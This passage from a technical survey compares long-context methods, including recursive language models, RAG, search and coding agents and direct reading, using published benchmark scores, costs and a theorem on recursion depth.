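| Direct reading | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Retrieval agent (keyword search and code) | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Summarizing agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent, with the text in files | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
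| RLM, depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The December 2025 version has the same results for the methods it includes, except that the depth-1 RLM scored 56.5% on OOLONG. The retrieval agent used keyword search on BrowseComp-Plus only. The summarizing agent used the small model GPT-5-nano to write summaries, to save money. On a sample of 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions, summaries by GPT-5 gave similar accuracy.

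On BrowseComp-Plus, the depth-1 RLM beat the summarizing agent by 21 points and the retrieval agent by 40. But keeping the text outside the prompt seems to have mattered far more than recursion. An RLM without sub-calls answered 132 of 150 questions correctly, one with sub-calls answered 137, and OpenCode answered 141. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

One run shows why sub-calls add so little here. The question was who won the beauty pageant in a particular year at a festival named after a vegetable stew. GPT-5 searched 8.3 million tokens for words such as "festival", and for "dinengdeng" and "La Union", a dish and a province not named in the question. One of the first documents contained a match. A sub-call on that document found the winner and two more confirmed the name, at a total cost of about eight cents.

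A smaller experiment varied the number of documents on 20 of these questions. With 1,000 documents, the RLM answered all 20 correctly and the version without sub-calls got 18 right. GPT-5 did clearly worse as the number of documents grew, whether it received them directly or a keyword search selected them first.

Sub-calls made the biggest difference on OOLONG, where they raised the RLM's score from 36% to 56%. Without them, the root model has to rely on rules about words, which can't reliably tell whether a question asks for a place or a person. However, the RLM led direct reading by only 12 points on 50 questions, and chance can move each score by about seven points. Cao and colleagues later found a lead of about 5 points in a test that *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes as covering 199 questions at 13 lengths from 1,000 to 4 million tokens.

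Earlier figures showed a larger lead for the RLM, about 35 points compared with 12 in the paper. *Breaking the Context Window*, the software company Maxim AI's summary of the October 2025 work, gives OOLONG scores at 132,000 tokens of 30.2 for GPT-5 and 64.7 for an RLM built entirely on GPT-5-mini.

An RLM's accuracy on OOLONG stays moderate partly because GPT-5 splits the work into too few sub-calls. It made about ten per question, so each would have had to label around 300 of the roughly 3,000 entries in a 131,000-token input. The instructions encouraged such large sub-calls by stating that each could handle about 500,000 characters.

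On OOLONG-Pairs, a recursive language model (RLM) that could run code but not make sub-calls scored 43.9%, so code accounts for about three quarters of the full RLM's gain over direct reading. OpenCode could also run code but scored 4.8%, perhaps because its model had to write out thousands of pairs instead of returning a variable.

RLMs look less useful for questions about ordinary documents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) compared an RLM with DELM, a system in which several agents share their findings in writing. DELM was more accurate on LongBench v2's multi-document questions, while the RLM was more accurate and cheaper on OOLONG. The paper's explanation is that one root model has to reconcile all the partial answers, which is easy when they are numbers and hard when they are prose. A combination of the two systems did best on both tests.

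### Cost per question

The table gives the average price of the model calls for each question, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Method | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | $0.13 ± 0.07 | – | $0.14 ± 0.02 | $0.16 ± 0.10 |
| Summarizing agent | $1.31 ± 1.46 | $0.57 ± 0.10 | $0.13 ± 0.01 | $0.13 ± 0.09 |
| RLM, depth 0 | $0.18 ± 0.56 | $0.44 ± 0.90 | $0.37 ± 0.42 | $0.69 ± 1.16 |
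| RLM, depth 1 | $0.11 ± 0.10 | $0.99 ± 1.22 | $0.43 ± 0.85 | $0.33 ± 0.20 |
| RLM, depth 2 | $0.15 ± 0.30 | $0.55 ± 0.69 | $1.10 ± 3.25 | $0.33 ± 0.44 |
| RLM, depth 3 | $0.15 ± 0.27 | $0.51 ± 0.54 | $0.51 ± 0.54 | $0.39 ± 0.32 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of RLMs as comparable to that of direct reading. Across the three tests other than BrowseComp-Plus, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median direct run, but on average the depth-1 RLM cost three times as much as direct reading on OOLONG and twice as much on OOLONG-Pairs.

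A few very expensive runs cause the difference. On OOLONG, the standard deviation of the depth-1 RLM's cost was twice the average, while direct reading cost almost the same every time. At depth 2, the average cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. The depth-3 figures for BrowseComp-Plus and OOLONG are identical, which may be a copying error.

RLMs save money when a question depends on only a small part of a very long text. In the December 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues calculate that GPT-5-mini would cost $1.50 to $2.75 to read 6 to 11 million tokens once. The RLM averaged $0.99, even with the more expensive GPT-5 as its root model.

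RLMs can also be slow. In the experiments, sub-calls ran one after another, so a loop of 500 calls took 500 times as long as one call. Running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the cost.

### Other models

Qwen3-Coder gained a great deal from the method but used it wastefully.

| Qwen3-Coder-480B, score (%) | Code questions | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
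| Direct reading | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarizing agent | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| RLM, depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |

Sub-calls lowered the model's score on the code questions by 10 points, or five questions out of 50. On OOLONG, it made about 500 sub-calls in an average successful run, despite an extra warning in its instructions against making too many. Its RLM runs on OOLONG cost an average of $0.61 each, ten times as much as direct reading.

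In the OOLONG-Pairs run with 8,515 pairs, Qwen3-Coder built its answer in a variable within the first few steps. It submitted the variable in the wrong format, and the harness rejected it. The model then reclassified the entries five times and finally wrote out a different answer, which was wrong. The run cost $1.12.

Small models struggle more with this method because it requires them to write working code. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 1,000 successful runs by Qwen3-Coder on unrelated tasks, after repairing the 16% of turns that marked the final answer incorrectly. Training raised the small model's RLM scores by a median of 28%, but they remained low, including 14% on BrowseComp-Plus and 5.2% on OOLONG-Pairs, according to *Context As An External Variable*.

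*Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5-mini with a variant in which each fresh root model continues from the previous one's saved notes. Accuracy rose from 87% to 92% on RULER, from 44% to 59% on BABILong, from 41% to 52% on LongBench v2, and from 14% to 38% on the part of OOLONG that uses real conversations, where the average cost rose from $0.14 to $0.44.

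The flattest curve comes from numerical data rather than text. *TimeRLM* (2026) had GPT-5.5 locate and measure anomalies in long series of numbers. As an RLM, it scored between 0.56 and 0.69 at all four lengths tested. When the model received the numbers as text in one prompt, its score was also flat but lower, between 0.18 and 0.23. The RLM's advantage had little to do with length, because the model was poor at reading even short columns of numbers and better at analyzing them with code.

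### Deeper recursion

The December 2025 version stopped at depth 1 and left deeper recursion to later work. Wang (2026) then tried depth 2 in *Think, But Don't Overthink* with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. The experiment used the first 20 S-NIAH questions and 20 OOLONG questions on inputs of 1,024 to 65,536 tokens.

| Accuracy (%) | DeepSeek, S-NIAH | Kimi, S-NIAH | DeepSeek, OOLONG | Kimi, OOLONG |
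|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 86.6 |
| RLM, depth 1 | 85.0 | 90.0 | 42.1 | 60.0 |
| RLM, depth 2 | 70.0 | 90.0 | 33.7 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 was never better than depth 1, and it was much slower. DeepSeek took 3.6 seconds per S-NIAH question when it read the input directly, 89.3 seconds at depth 1 and 344.5 seconds at depth 2. Kimi took up to 545.5 seconds per question at depth 2. Switching from direct reading to an RLM multiplied token use and cost, but going from depth 1 to depth 2 did not always increase them further. On S-NIAH, DeepSeek's token use fell from about 25,200 at depth 1 to 20,100 at depth 2, which Wang attributes to runs that failed early or got stuck.

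The logs contain several kinds of error. In one S-NIAH question, DeepSeek had to find "magic numbers" planted in the text, but at depth 2 it answered with the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126), which it had learned in training. Kimi sometimes returned a line of Python instead of the value the line would have printed. DeepSeek spent 741 seconds on one comparison and gave a long explanation instead of the short answer requested.

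However, Wang's results are weak evidence about long inputs. Wang ran each setting only once, on 20 questions, so the fall from 42.1% to 33.7% could easily be chance. The apparent gain of 42 points from using an RLM is also unreliable, because DeepSeek's score of 0% with direct reading was an artifact. According to an appendix, the model had found the answers but worded them in a way the scoring program rejected.

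The OOLONG inputs may also have been very short. In one logged question, DeepSeek counted four abbreviations and three entities. OOLONG has roughly 25 entries per 1,000 tokens, spread over six categories, so such small counts suggest an input of about 1,000 tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that direct reading worked better on short texts. Kimi showed the same pattern more strongly, scoring 27 points higher when reading directly.

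GPT-5 shows the opposite pattern to Wang's models. Its score on OOLONG-Pairs rose from 58.0% at depth 1 to 65.5% at depth 2 and 76.0% at depth 3, with little change in average cost. On the other three tests, the differences between depths 1 and 3 could be due to chance. At the higher depths, GPT-5 could choose between a plain call and a full RLM for each subtask, and was instructed to save full RLMs for complex work. A strong model may be better than weaker ones at avoiding unnecessary RLM sessions. The two studies used different models, questions and input lengths, so comparing them can't show whether this explains the opposite patterns.

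### The theorem on recursion and active context

In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (ICML 2026), Yang, Srebro and Li prove a theorem about a model that can call itself on a subproblem, in a fresh context, and receive only the answer. The harness sets the old context aside while the new call runs, so the theorem distinguishes the longest single context the model ever attends to, *S*, from the total length of all the contexts set aside.

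For an input of length *n*, they write RM(*S*, *D*, *T*) for the problems that such a system can solve with active contexts of at most *S* tokens, recursion depth *D* and *T* generated tokens. Their main theorem is

$$\mathsf{TIME}\left(2^{O(S(n))}\right)\subseteq \mathsf{RM}\left(O(S(n)),\infty,\infty\right),\qquad S(n)\ge n$$

A system with active contexts proportional in size to *S* and no limit on recursion depth can solve any problem that a computer could solve in a number of steps exponential in *S*.

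| Recursion depth | What a system with active context *S* can solve |
|---|---|
| No recursion | Problems that take at most about *S*² steps |
| Constant depth | Problems that need an amount of memory proportional to *S* |
| Unlimited depth | Problems that take up to exponentially many steps in *S* |

For example, in a computer that changes one memory cell at a time, the content of a cell after step 1,000 depends on a few cells after step 999, which each depend on a few cells after step 998. A recursive model can compute a cell at a given step by calling itself for the earlier cells. Each call has to hold only the original input, a step number and a position. The step number takes few digits even when the computation is enormous, so each context stays small.

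Yang and colleagues also trained models to work this way. A 3-billion-parameter model learned to solve logic puzzles by trying one assumption at a time in separate calls. It got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, which were longer than any in its training. Much larger models scored at most 52.9% on the hard puzzles, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but they had no special training. A test on the board game Go, using a 4 × 4 board, is fairer because all the models had the same size and training time. On positions that needed longer searches than those in training, the recursive model reproduced 38.5% of the searches exactly, compared with 1.0% for a model that kept all its reasoning in one context. The recursive model's longest active context was 54 tokens, compared with 16,356 for the single-context model.

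The theorem proves little about how real models read long documents. It assumes that *S* is at least *n*, so the whole input has to fit in the active context. Yang and colleagues point out that recursion doesn't help a model find a specific fact in a long text unless the model has some other way to fetch the right passage. An RLM can search the stored text with code, but the theorem doesn't cover that ability. GPT-5's success on 8 million tokens is therefore not an instance of the result.

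The theorem also doesn't limit time or cost. The recursion may have to be exponentially deep, and calls may solve the same subproblem repeatedly unless the system stores earlier answers.

The proof constructs an idealized model that never makes a mistake. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a real model's errors can build up with depth, and add that a single long chain of reasoning has the same problem.

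They also prove that recursion of constant depth can solve only the problems that a single context with summaries can solve. Most of Zhang and colleagues' results use depth 1, yet their RLM beat the summarizing agent by 21 points on BrowseComp-Plus. The proof concerns what a perfect system could compute, so it doesn't rule out a difference in how often real systems succeed.

According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), a recursive model needs fewer training examples than one that reasons in a single context, but the single-context model catches up on problems like those in training when it has enough examples. Hiding irrelevant text helps mainly on problems unlike those in training, where a model that sees everything may have learned to rely on misleading cues.

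## Which method does best on the same questions?

No method does best every time when the same model answers the same questions. Strong models often do best by reading the whole text, if it fits in their context window and the question depends on a few connected passages. Weaker models usually gain from search or code. On counting questions, even strong models do better with a coding agent, because a program can do the counting. Small differences between tasks can reverse the ranking of methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, run as an RLM, solved 92% of problems that asked for conflicting memos and 2% of problems that asked for matching programs.

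### Reading a novel or searching it

*SagaScale* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,124 questions about 103 novels. The English novels average more than 250,000 tokens and the Chinese ones more than 320,000. A model wrote the questions using encyclopedia articles about each book, and the researchers removed any question that any of four leading models could answer without the text. One remaining question is what let Toad escape after he confessed to an engine driver. The answer is that the train passed through a tunnel.

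They compared direct reading with two ways of searching. Single-search RAG gave the model the three 512-token chunks most similar to the question. Iterative search let the model make up to eight such searches, rewording its query each time.

All three methods did worse on longer books. Accuracy on the full set of books, which run up to a million tokens, was lower than on the books under 128,000 tokens by 6.8 points for single search, 6.3 for direct reading and 5.5 for iterative search. These figures understate the effect of length because the full set includes the short books. Using the number of questions in each group to exclude the short books gives losses of about 8.0, 7.4 and 6.4 points. The short group has only 20 novels, so differences of about a point between methods are too small to rank them. The direct-reading figure presumably covers only models with million-token context windows,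 since the others scored zero on any book that did not fit.

Direct reading by Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception, with stable accuracy at every length. GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash all declined.

The methods differ much more in overall accuracy than in how much their accuracy changes with input length. The table averages the published scores over nine model configurations with windows of 128,000 or 200,000 tokens and five with windows of a million. Some models appear twice, once with reasoning and once without.

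| Models and books | Single search (%) | Iterative search (%) | Direct reading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller windows, books that fit | 53.3 | 59.7 | 59.1 |
| Smaller windows, all books | 48.7 | 57.9 | – |
| Million-token windows, all books | 48.0 | 55.1 | 68.4 |

With a million-token window, direct reading beat iterative search by 13 points on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.6% by reading and 60.6% by searching. Only GPT-4.1 mini did about equally well both ways.

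Among the models with smaller windows, direct reading tied with iterative search, partly because of formatting mistakes. On long prompts, o1 failed to put its answer in the required format 31.1% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning failed 26.7% of the time. If their badly formatted answers were right as often as the others, direct reading would have scored about 75% instead of 51.7% for o1, and about 73% instead of 53.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both adjusted scores are well above the same models' scores with iterative search.

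The search methods also retrieved very little text. Three chunks come to about 1,500 tokens, or 0.6% of a 250,000-token novel, and even eight searches return at most 12,000 tokens. In the Databricks experiments, GPT-4o improved by 30 points when the number of chunks rose from one to 125. Retrieving more text would probably have narrowed the gap on the novels too.

Iterative search helped some models far more than others. Du, Hu and colleagues explain this with a simple model. After each search, the model answers correctly with probability *a*, answers wrongly with probability *e*, or searches again. If the searches are independent and unlimited, its accuracy is

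$$\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(1-a-e)^i\,a=\frac{a}{a+e}$$

A single search gives accuracy *a* whatever the value of *e*, because a wrong guess scores the same as no answer. In iterative search, a wrong guess ends the run, so the remaining searches go unused. Claude Opus 4 with reasoning was wrong in 12.3% of the answers it attempted after a single search, and iterative search raised its score from 47.6% to 64.8%. DeepSeek-R1 was wrong in 22.0%, and its score fell from 48.8% to 40.3%. The formula ranks the two models correctly under iterative search, but its predictions of 88% and 78% are far too high. Searches aren't independent, since when the first search fails on a question, the next often fails too.

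### Choosing between RAG and direct reading

*LaRA* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether RAG or direct reading is better. Earlier studies disagreed, partly because some used texts of 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, where 5 to 20 chunks amount to most of the text. Li and colleagues wrote 2,326 questions about novels, financial statements and academic papers. They chose texts just under 32,000 or 128,000 tokens, so no model had to read a shortened text. RAG supplied five chunks of 600 tokens, found by combining embeddings with keyword search.

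The table shows the direct-reading score minus the RAG score, in percentage points. Positive numbers favor direct reading.

| Type of question | Average of 11 models, 32,000 | Average of 11 models, 128,000 | GPT-4o, 128,000 | Qwen2.5-7B, 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a fact | +0.1 | −5.3 | +5.5 | −5.1 |
| Reasoning or calculating | +4.7 | −1.4 | +9.1 | −6.2 |
| Comparing two parts of the text | +15.2 | +14.3 | +23.9 | +10.3 |
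| Recognizing that the text has no answer | −10.4 | −22.4 | −11.0 | −28.5 |
| All four | +2.4 | −3.7 | +6.9 | −7.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that RAG overtakes direct reading as texts get longer, but most of the reversal comes from one model, Mistral NeMo. It scored 15.2% when reading 128,000-token texts directly and 53.3% with RAG. Without it, RAG's average lead at that length shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2. Direct reading was also ahead on the questions that had an answer, by an average of 6.7 points at 32,000 tokens and 2.6 at 128,000.

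Almost every model did better on comparison questions with direct reading. A search matches the wording of the question, which often describes one side of the comparison in detail and the other only vaguely. If someone describes Harrow's closure of its York shop and asks how the reasons differed from those for an earlier closure, a search will easily find the York passage but find the other only by luck.

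RAG does better on unanswerable questions because the model reads less text. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* reran the LaRA questions with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and varied the number of chunks. These are the four models' average scores in percent on the longer texts.

| Text given to the model | Finding a fact | Reasoning | Comparing | No answer | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
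| 5 chunks | 61.7 | 62.6 | 34.1 | 71.6 | 57.5 |
| 25 chunks | 80.0 | 75.3 | 48.1 | 55.6 | 64.8 |
| 50 chunks | 80.3 | 74.3 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 64.9 |
| Whole text | 88.0 | 76.9 | 56.6 | 58.4 | 70.0 |

With five chunks, a model often declines to answer because it lacks evidence. This is correct when no evidence exists, but not when the search missed it. With 50 chunks, the advantage on unanswerable questions was gone, but fact-finding had improved by almost 19 points. Direct reading still did best overall.

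The same study tested Self-Route, which first shows the model the retrieved chunks and gives it the whole text only if it judges them insufficient. At 32,000 tokens, Self-Route matched direct reading at 74.0%. At 128,000 tokens, it scored 62.4%, almost 8 points below direct reading. The model can't reliably judge whether the chunks are sufficient because it doesn't know what the search missed.

### A collection too long to read

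*Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) compares methods on 800 PDF documents totaling 12.2 million tokens, too many for a model to read directly. The scores below are percentages on a test set of 500 questions. "Single search" refers to a commercial service run by Google or OpenAI. The search agent can make repeated keyword searches and look at images of the pages it finds.

| Model | Single search | Search agent | RLM |
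|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78.6 | 82.2 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 80.6 | 70.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 67.8 | 64.2 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6 | 77.7 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.8 | 58.5 | – |

The search agent beat the RLM by 4 to 10 points with all three models that ran both. About 83% of the full set of questions need only a single page, so an RLM's ability to process large parts of a collection adds little. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read more than 270 million tokens as an RLM, which cost $850, and still scored 10 points lower than it did as a search agent.

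The advantage of repeated search over single search is harder to interpret because the search services differed in quality. Gemini models already scored well with a single search through Google's service, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 13 points lower when it had to run its own searches. GPT-5 scored 28 points higher when it ran its own, but OpenAI's service had retrieved little useful text for it in the single search.

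### Four tasks and four harnesses

*LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with direct reading and with four harnesses, on tasks where a model has to decide what to look at next based on what it has already found.

| Task | Text | Required answer |
|---|---|---|
| People search | Documents about 160 people, 120,000 to 128,000 tokens | The five people who meet three to five conditions |
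| Conflicting memos | 700 memos with 2,500 statements, about 65,000 tokens | The 15 memos that contradict the others |
| Execution tracing | 320 records of past Python calculations, about 121,000 tokens | The eight records that answer an eight-step query, and its result |
| Program pairs | 200 Python programs, about 100,000 tokens | The five pairs of programs that behave identically |

An answer counts only if it is exactly right, so a list with 14 of the 15 memos scores zero. The harnesses were an RLM; the coding agent OpenCode; mini-swe-agent, a simpler coding agent that works through a command line; and ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. ReAct's tools here were embedding search and a document reader.

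The scores for GPT-5.6 Sol follow, with the average cost per problem.

| Task | Direct reading | RLM | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People search | 58%, $0.69 | 44%, $0.66 | 56%, $1.72 | 42%, $0.32 | 32%, $1.40 |
| Conflicting memos | 44%, $1.17 | 92%, $7.23 | 10%, $3.11 | 100%, $0.58 | 6%, $2.77 |
| Execution tracing | 94%, $0.65 | 76%, $1.47 | 96%, $1.37 | 88%, $1.02 | 82%, $0.87 |
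| Program pairs | 44%, $0.78 | 2%, $7.86 | 0%, $5.41 | 42%, $1.34 | 52%, $2.68 |
| Average | 60.0%, $0.82 | 53.5%, $4.30 | 40.5%, $2.90 | 68.0%, $0.82 | 43.0%, $1.93 |

All the scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 problems per task. Chance can move a score near 50% by about seven points, so differences of a few points between methods mean little.

In the conflicting-memos problems, no memo looks wrong when read alone. For example, one memo might state that Ms. Lee teaches Algebra 101 and another that she teaches on Monday at 9 a.m., which together contradict a third memo that puts the Algebra 101 teacher on Friday at 2 p.m. Each problem has 440 claims that follow from two others, and 15 of them have been altered. A model that reads the memos directly has to check all 440 correctly to produce a perfect list. With an error rate of only 0.2% per claim, it would do so about 41% of the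 time, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 44%.

With mini-swe-agent, the model collected the statements in a table and ran a script that joined pairs of facts and checked every claim. It wrote only about 13,000 tokens per problem, or roughly five per statement, so code must have extracted most of the facts. The RLM sent pieces of the text to other model calls and combined their reports. This found most of the conflicts, but the calls produced 283,000 tokens per problem. At $20 per million output tokens, they account for about $5.70 of the $7.23 cost per problem. The RLM could also use the cheaper approach, because its root model can write the same script.

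The task suits scripts unusually well because Pham and colleagues generated the memos from a database of relationships, using several set wordings for each type, and a program can learn these patterns. The managers who write Harrow's shop entries follow no such patterns, so a model would have to read the entries to extract the facts, and the cost would be closer to the RLM's.

OpenCode and ReAct both failed here. OpenCode kept rereading the memos or made separate calls to check overlapping parts. ReAct searched for memos similar to a suspicious one, which tends to return memos on the same topic that lack the two facts that disprove the suspicious memo.

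The 200 programs make 19,900 possible pairs. The programs fall into ten groups of 20, and those in each group appear to solve the same problem. Five of the groups contain two correct programs and 18 that were altered in details such as counting values greater than a target instead of greater than or equal to it. The other five groups contain only altered programs.

The RLM used its calls to work out what each program was for and sorted the programs into families. This removes the pairs that were already easy to tell apart. Even perfect sorting leaves 1,900 pairs of near-copies, 190 in each family, that are hard to tell apart. The root model still had too many candidates at this final comparison and solved 2% of the problems at $7.86 each, while direct reading solved 44% at $0.78 each.

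ReAct did best on this task, at 52%, although its lead over direct reading could be chance. When the query is itself a program, an embedding search returns programs that seem to have the same purpose, which are the ones to compare. The same search failed on the memos because a similar memo usually isn't the evidence the model needs.

In the people search, a condition such as "enjoys fruit" may appear as a fondness for watermelon, while someone with a watermelon-scented candle doesn't qualify. A keyword search misses the first person and wrongly returns the second. For every question, one condition applies to at most 16 of the 160 people. With four conditions, checking everyone against all of them takes 640 judgments, while starting with the rarest condition takes 160 plus at most 48. However, the rarest condition isn't known in advance. With GPT-5.6 Sol, no harness beat direct reading.

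Execution tracing is better suited to search because the output of one step becomes the input of the next, so a model can look up the exact value. It then has to choose among 20 records with the same input and output, only one of which contains the right function. OpenCode scored 96%, and direct reading scored 94% at half the cost.

Pham and colleagues also ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 50 questions from each of two older tests, at lengths of about 90,000 to 131,000 tokens.

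| Method | OOLONG, synthetic | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct reading | 64%, $0.69 | 62%, $0.53 |
| RLM | 78%, $3.70 | 62%, $0.64 |
| OpenCode | 74%, $2.08 | 60%, $0.46 |
| mini-swe-agent | 86%, $0.22 | 68%, $0.19 |
| ReAct | 70%, $0.75 | 68%, $0.35 |

Every harness beat direct reading on OOLONG's counting questions, and mini-swe-agent's 22-point lead is too large to attribute to chance. On LongBench v2, all five methods scored within eight points of each other. The RLM beat direct reading on OOLONG by 14 points, close to the 12 points that Zhang and colleagues found with GPT-5. However, mini-swe-agent scored higher than the RLM at a seventeenth of the cost.

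### Why weaker models gained more from harnesses

The table gives each model's average over the four LongHarness tasks.

| Model | Direct reading (%) | Best harness (%) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0 | 68.0, mini-swe-agent | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0 | 25.0, mini-swe-agent | 15.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5 | 42.5, mini-swe-agent | 33.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0 | 38.5, OpenCode | 38.5 |
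| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0 | 1.5, OpenCode | 1.5 |

A harness can help a weak model by replacing a step the model does badly with one it does well. Qwen3.8-27B solved none of the tracing problems when it read 320 records at once, but it solved 92% with OpenCode, which let it look up each value and compare a few functions at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 94% by reading alone, so it had little room to improve. On program pairs, where the hard step is telling near-copies apart, Qwen3.8-27B scored zero with every harness.

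Exact scoring also enlarges the gains of models in the middle of the range. Suppose a model has to identify five people and gets each one right independently. If its success rate per person rises from 50% to 90%, its chance of a perfect answer rises from 3% to 59%. A further rise to 95% increases that chance only to 77%. Kimi K2.6's score barely improved, possibly because its accuracy on each part of an answer stayed too low for any gains to show.

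The gains are somewhat inflated because each one uses the harness that turned out best for that model. Qwen3.8-27B scored zero on all four tasks with ReAct. Weak models can also cost more than strong ones. Qwen3.8-27B with OpenCode averaged $7.06 per problem, while GPT-5.6 Sol reading directly scored higher and averaged $0.82. Part of that difference arises because Pham and colleagues charged Qwen's input at the full rate, with no discount for text the model had already processed.

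LaRA shows the same pattern with a much simpler method. RAG greatly improved Mistral NeMo's accuracy and helped most small models on long texts, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did better overall with the full text in the prompt.

### Which method leads, by question type and length

The next table includes only comparisons in which the same model answered the same questions with different methods. "Empty" means that none of the studies described so far made such a comparison.

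| Type of question | Up to about 130,000 tokens | 130,000 to 1 million | More than 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Direct reading for strong models, RAG for weak ones | Iterative search, against doubtful baselines | Search and coding agents |
| Multi-hop | Direct reading and iterative search about level | Direct reading on novels, otherwise about level | Coding agents |
| Aggregation | Coding agents | Coding agents on lists of entries, R3CON on sets of documents | Running notes ahead of RAG, other methods untested |
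| Comparing every item with every other | RLMs or coding agents if code can do the matching, otherwise no clear leader | Empty | Empty |
| Following a long series of changes | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Text has no answer | RAG with few chunks | Empty | Empty |

Several cells are based on little evidence. For finding single facts in inputs of 130,000 to a million tokens, the evidence comes from Nvidia's needle and RULER tests, where the models reading the input directly probably missed part of the text. Direct reading may work just as well with the newest models, which find almost all stated facts in 512,000-token inputs.

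On multi-hop questions about novels, the SagaScale scores favor direct reading, which conflicts with other results at similar lengths. Cao and colleagues found that Codex and direct reading did equally well on LongBench v2, and Belcak and colleagues found a small advantage for search on Loong. The SagaScale searches returned three chunks at a time from an embedding index, while coding agents can scan the whole file for a name and open the surrounding pages. Direct reading may therefore matter less for novels than the SagaScale scores suggest.

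The best method for aggregation questions depends on the material. Codex did best on OOLONG, where each entry fits on one line. On million-token sets of long documents, Theologitis and colleagues found that their own system, R3CON, did far better than an agent that wrote code. On CorpusQA, keeping running notes worked better than RAG above a million tokens, but both scored too low to be usable.

The row on long series of changes is empty because StateBench and the ball-and-cup puzzles tested only direct reading. A coding agent would probably do very well on generated lists of swaps, but it is much less clear how well it would do on a novel or a company archive that describes changes in ordinary prose.

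### What weakens the comparisons

Shortening a text to fit a model's context window can lower accuracy. Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from an earlier test, ∞Bench, about books averaging 184,000 tokens. The model scored 67.7% when they cut the middle out of each book that was too long for the window, and 87.9% when they instead split those books into parts, asked the question about each part and took a vote. GPT-4o scored 76.0% on the cut texts. At least some of Qwen2.5-7B's 20-point gain came from evidence that the cuts had removed.

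Counting overflow as failure also distorts the result. In SagaScale, direct reading averages 27.7% over all models, against 55.8% for iterative search. On the books that fit each model's window, direct reading does better, averaging 62.4% against 58.0% for iterative search. Direct readers in He and colleagues' tests also received shortened texts.

LongHarness Bench gave each problem a budget of 3 million tokens, counting everything the model read in every call. A model that carries a 100,000-token history would use this up in 30 steps, even though most of that text is cached and costs a tenth as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash with OpenCode averaged 2.5 to 2.8 million input tokens on each of the four tasks, so many of its runs probably ended because the budget ran out. The limit doesn't seem to have been strict, since Kimi K2.6 averaged 5.8 million on one task.

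A limit on the number of steps can also change which model does best. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, Gemini 3 Pro led when agents could take about ten steps but fell behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they could take at most three. After one query with the same search tool, people got about half the questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got about 12%.

**Tests chosen by a method's inventors.** *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* proposes LDAR, which trains a small network to decide how far down the similarity ranking to take passages. On the longer LaRA texts, LDAR scored 76.2% with the four commercial models, against 70.0% for direct reading, and used about half the tokens. But the researchers trained it on 80% of the LaRA questions and tested it on the rest. Its lead was smaller on two sets of questions it had not trained on, where it scored 81.8% against 78.0% for direct reading and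 61.0% against 59.0%. Likewise, RLMs gained most on OOLONG-Pairs, which Zhang and colleagues wrote themselves.

Pham and colleagues designed their tasks to separate harnesses widely, filling them with near-copies and misleading passages. The gaps they found are therefore larger than usual. The eight-point spread on LongBench v2 is probably a better guide to how much harnesses differ on ordinary questions about documents.

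Few experiments vary both length and method. LongHarness Bench uses one length per task, and *Route Before Retrieve* (2026) notes that most benchmarks comparing RAG with direct reading stop at 128,000 tokens. LaRA tests two lengths, but the longer texts are different documents, such as annual reports in place of quarterly ones. GPT-4o's direct-reading score on its reasoning questions rose from 75.5% at 32,000 tokens to 79.4% at 128,000, which suggests the questions about the longer texts were easier. SagaScale covers a wider range of lengths, but its longer texts are also different books.

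Zhang and colleagues came closest to the right design by asking the same BrowseComp-Plus questions about collections of different sizes. But they used 20 questions, so a score near 50% can move by 11 points by chance.

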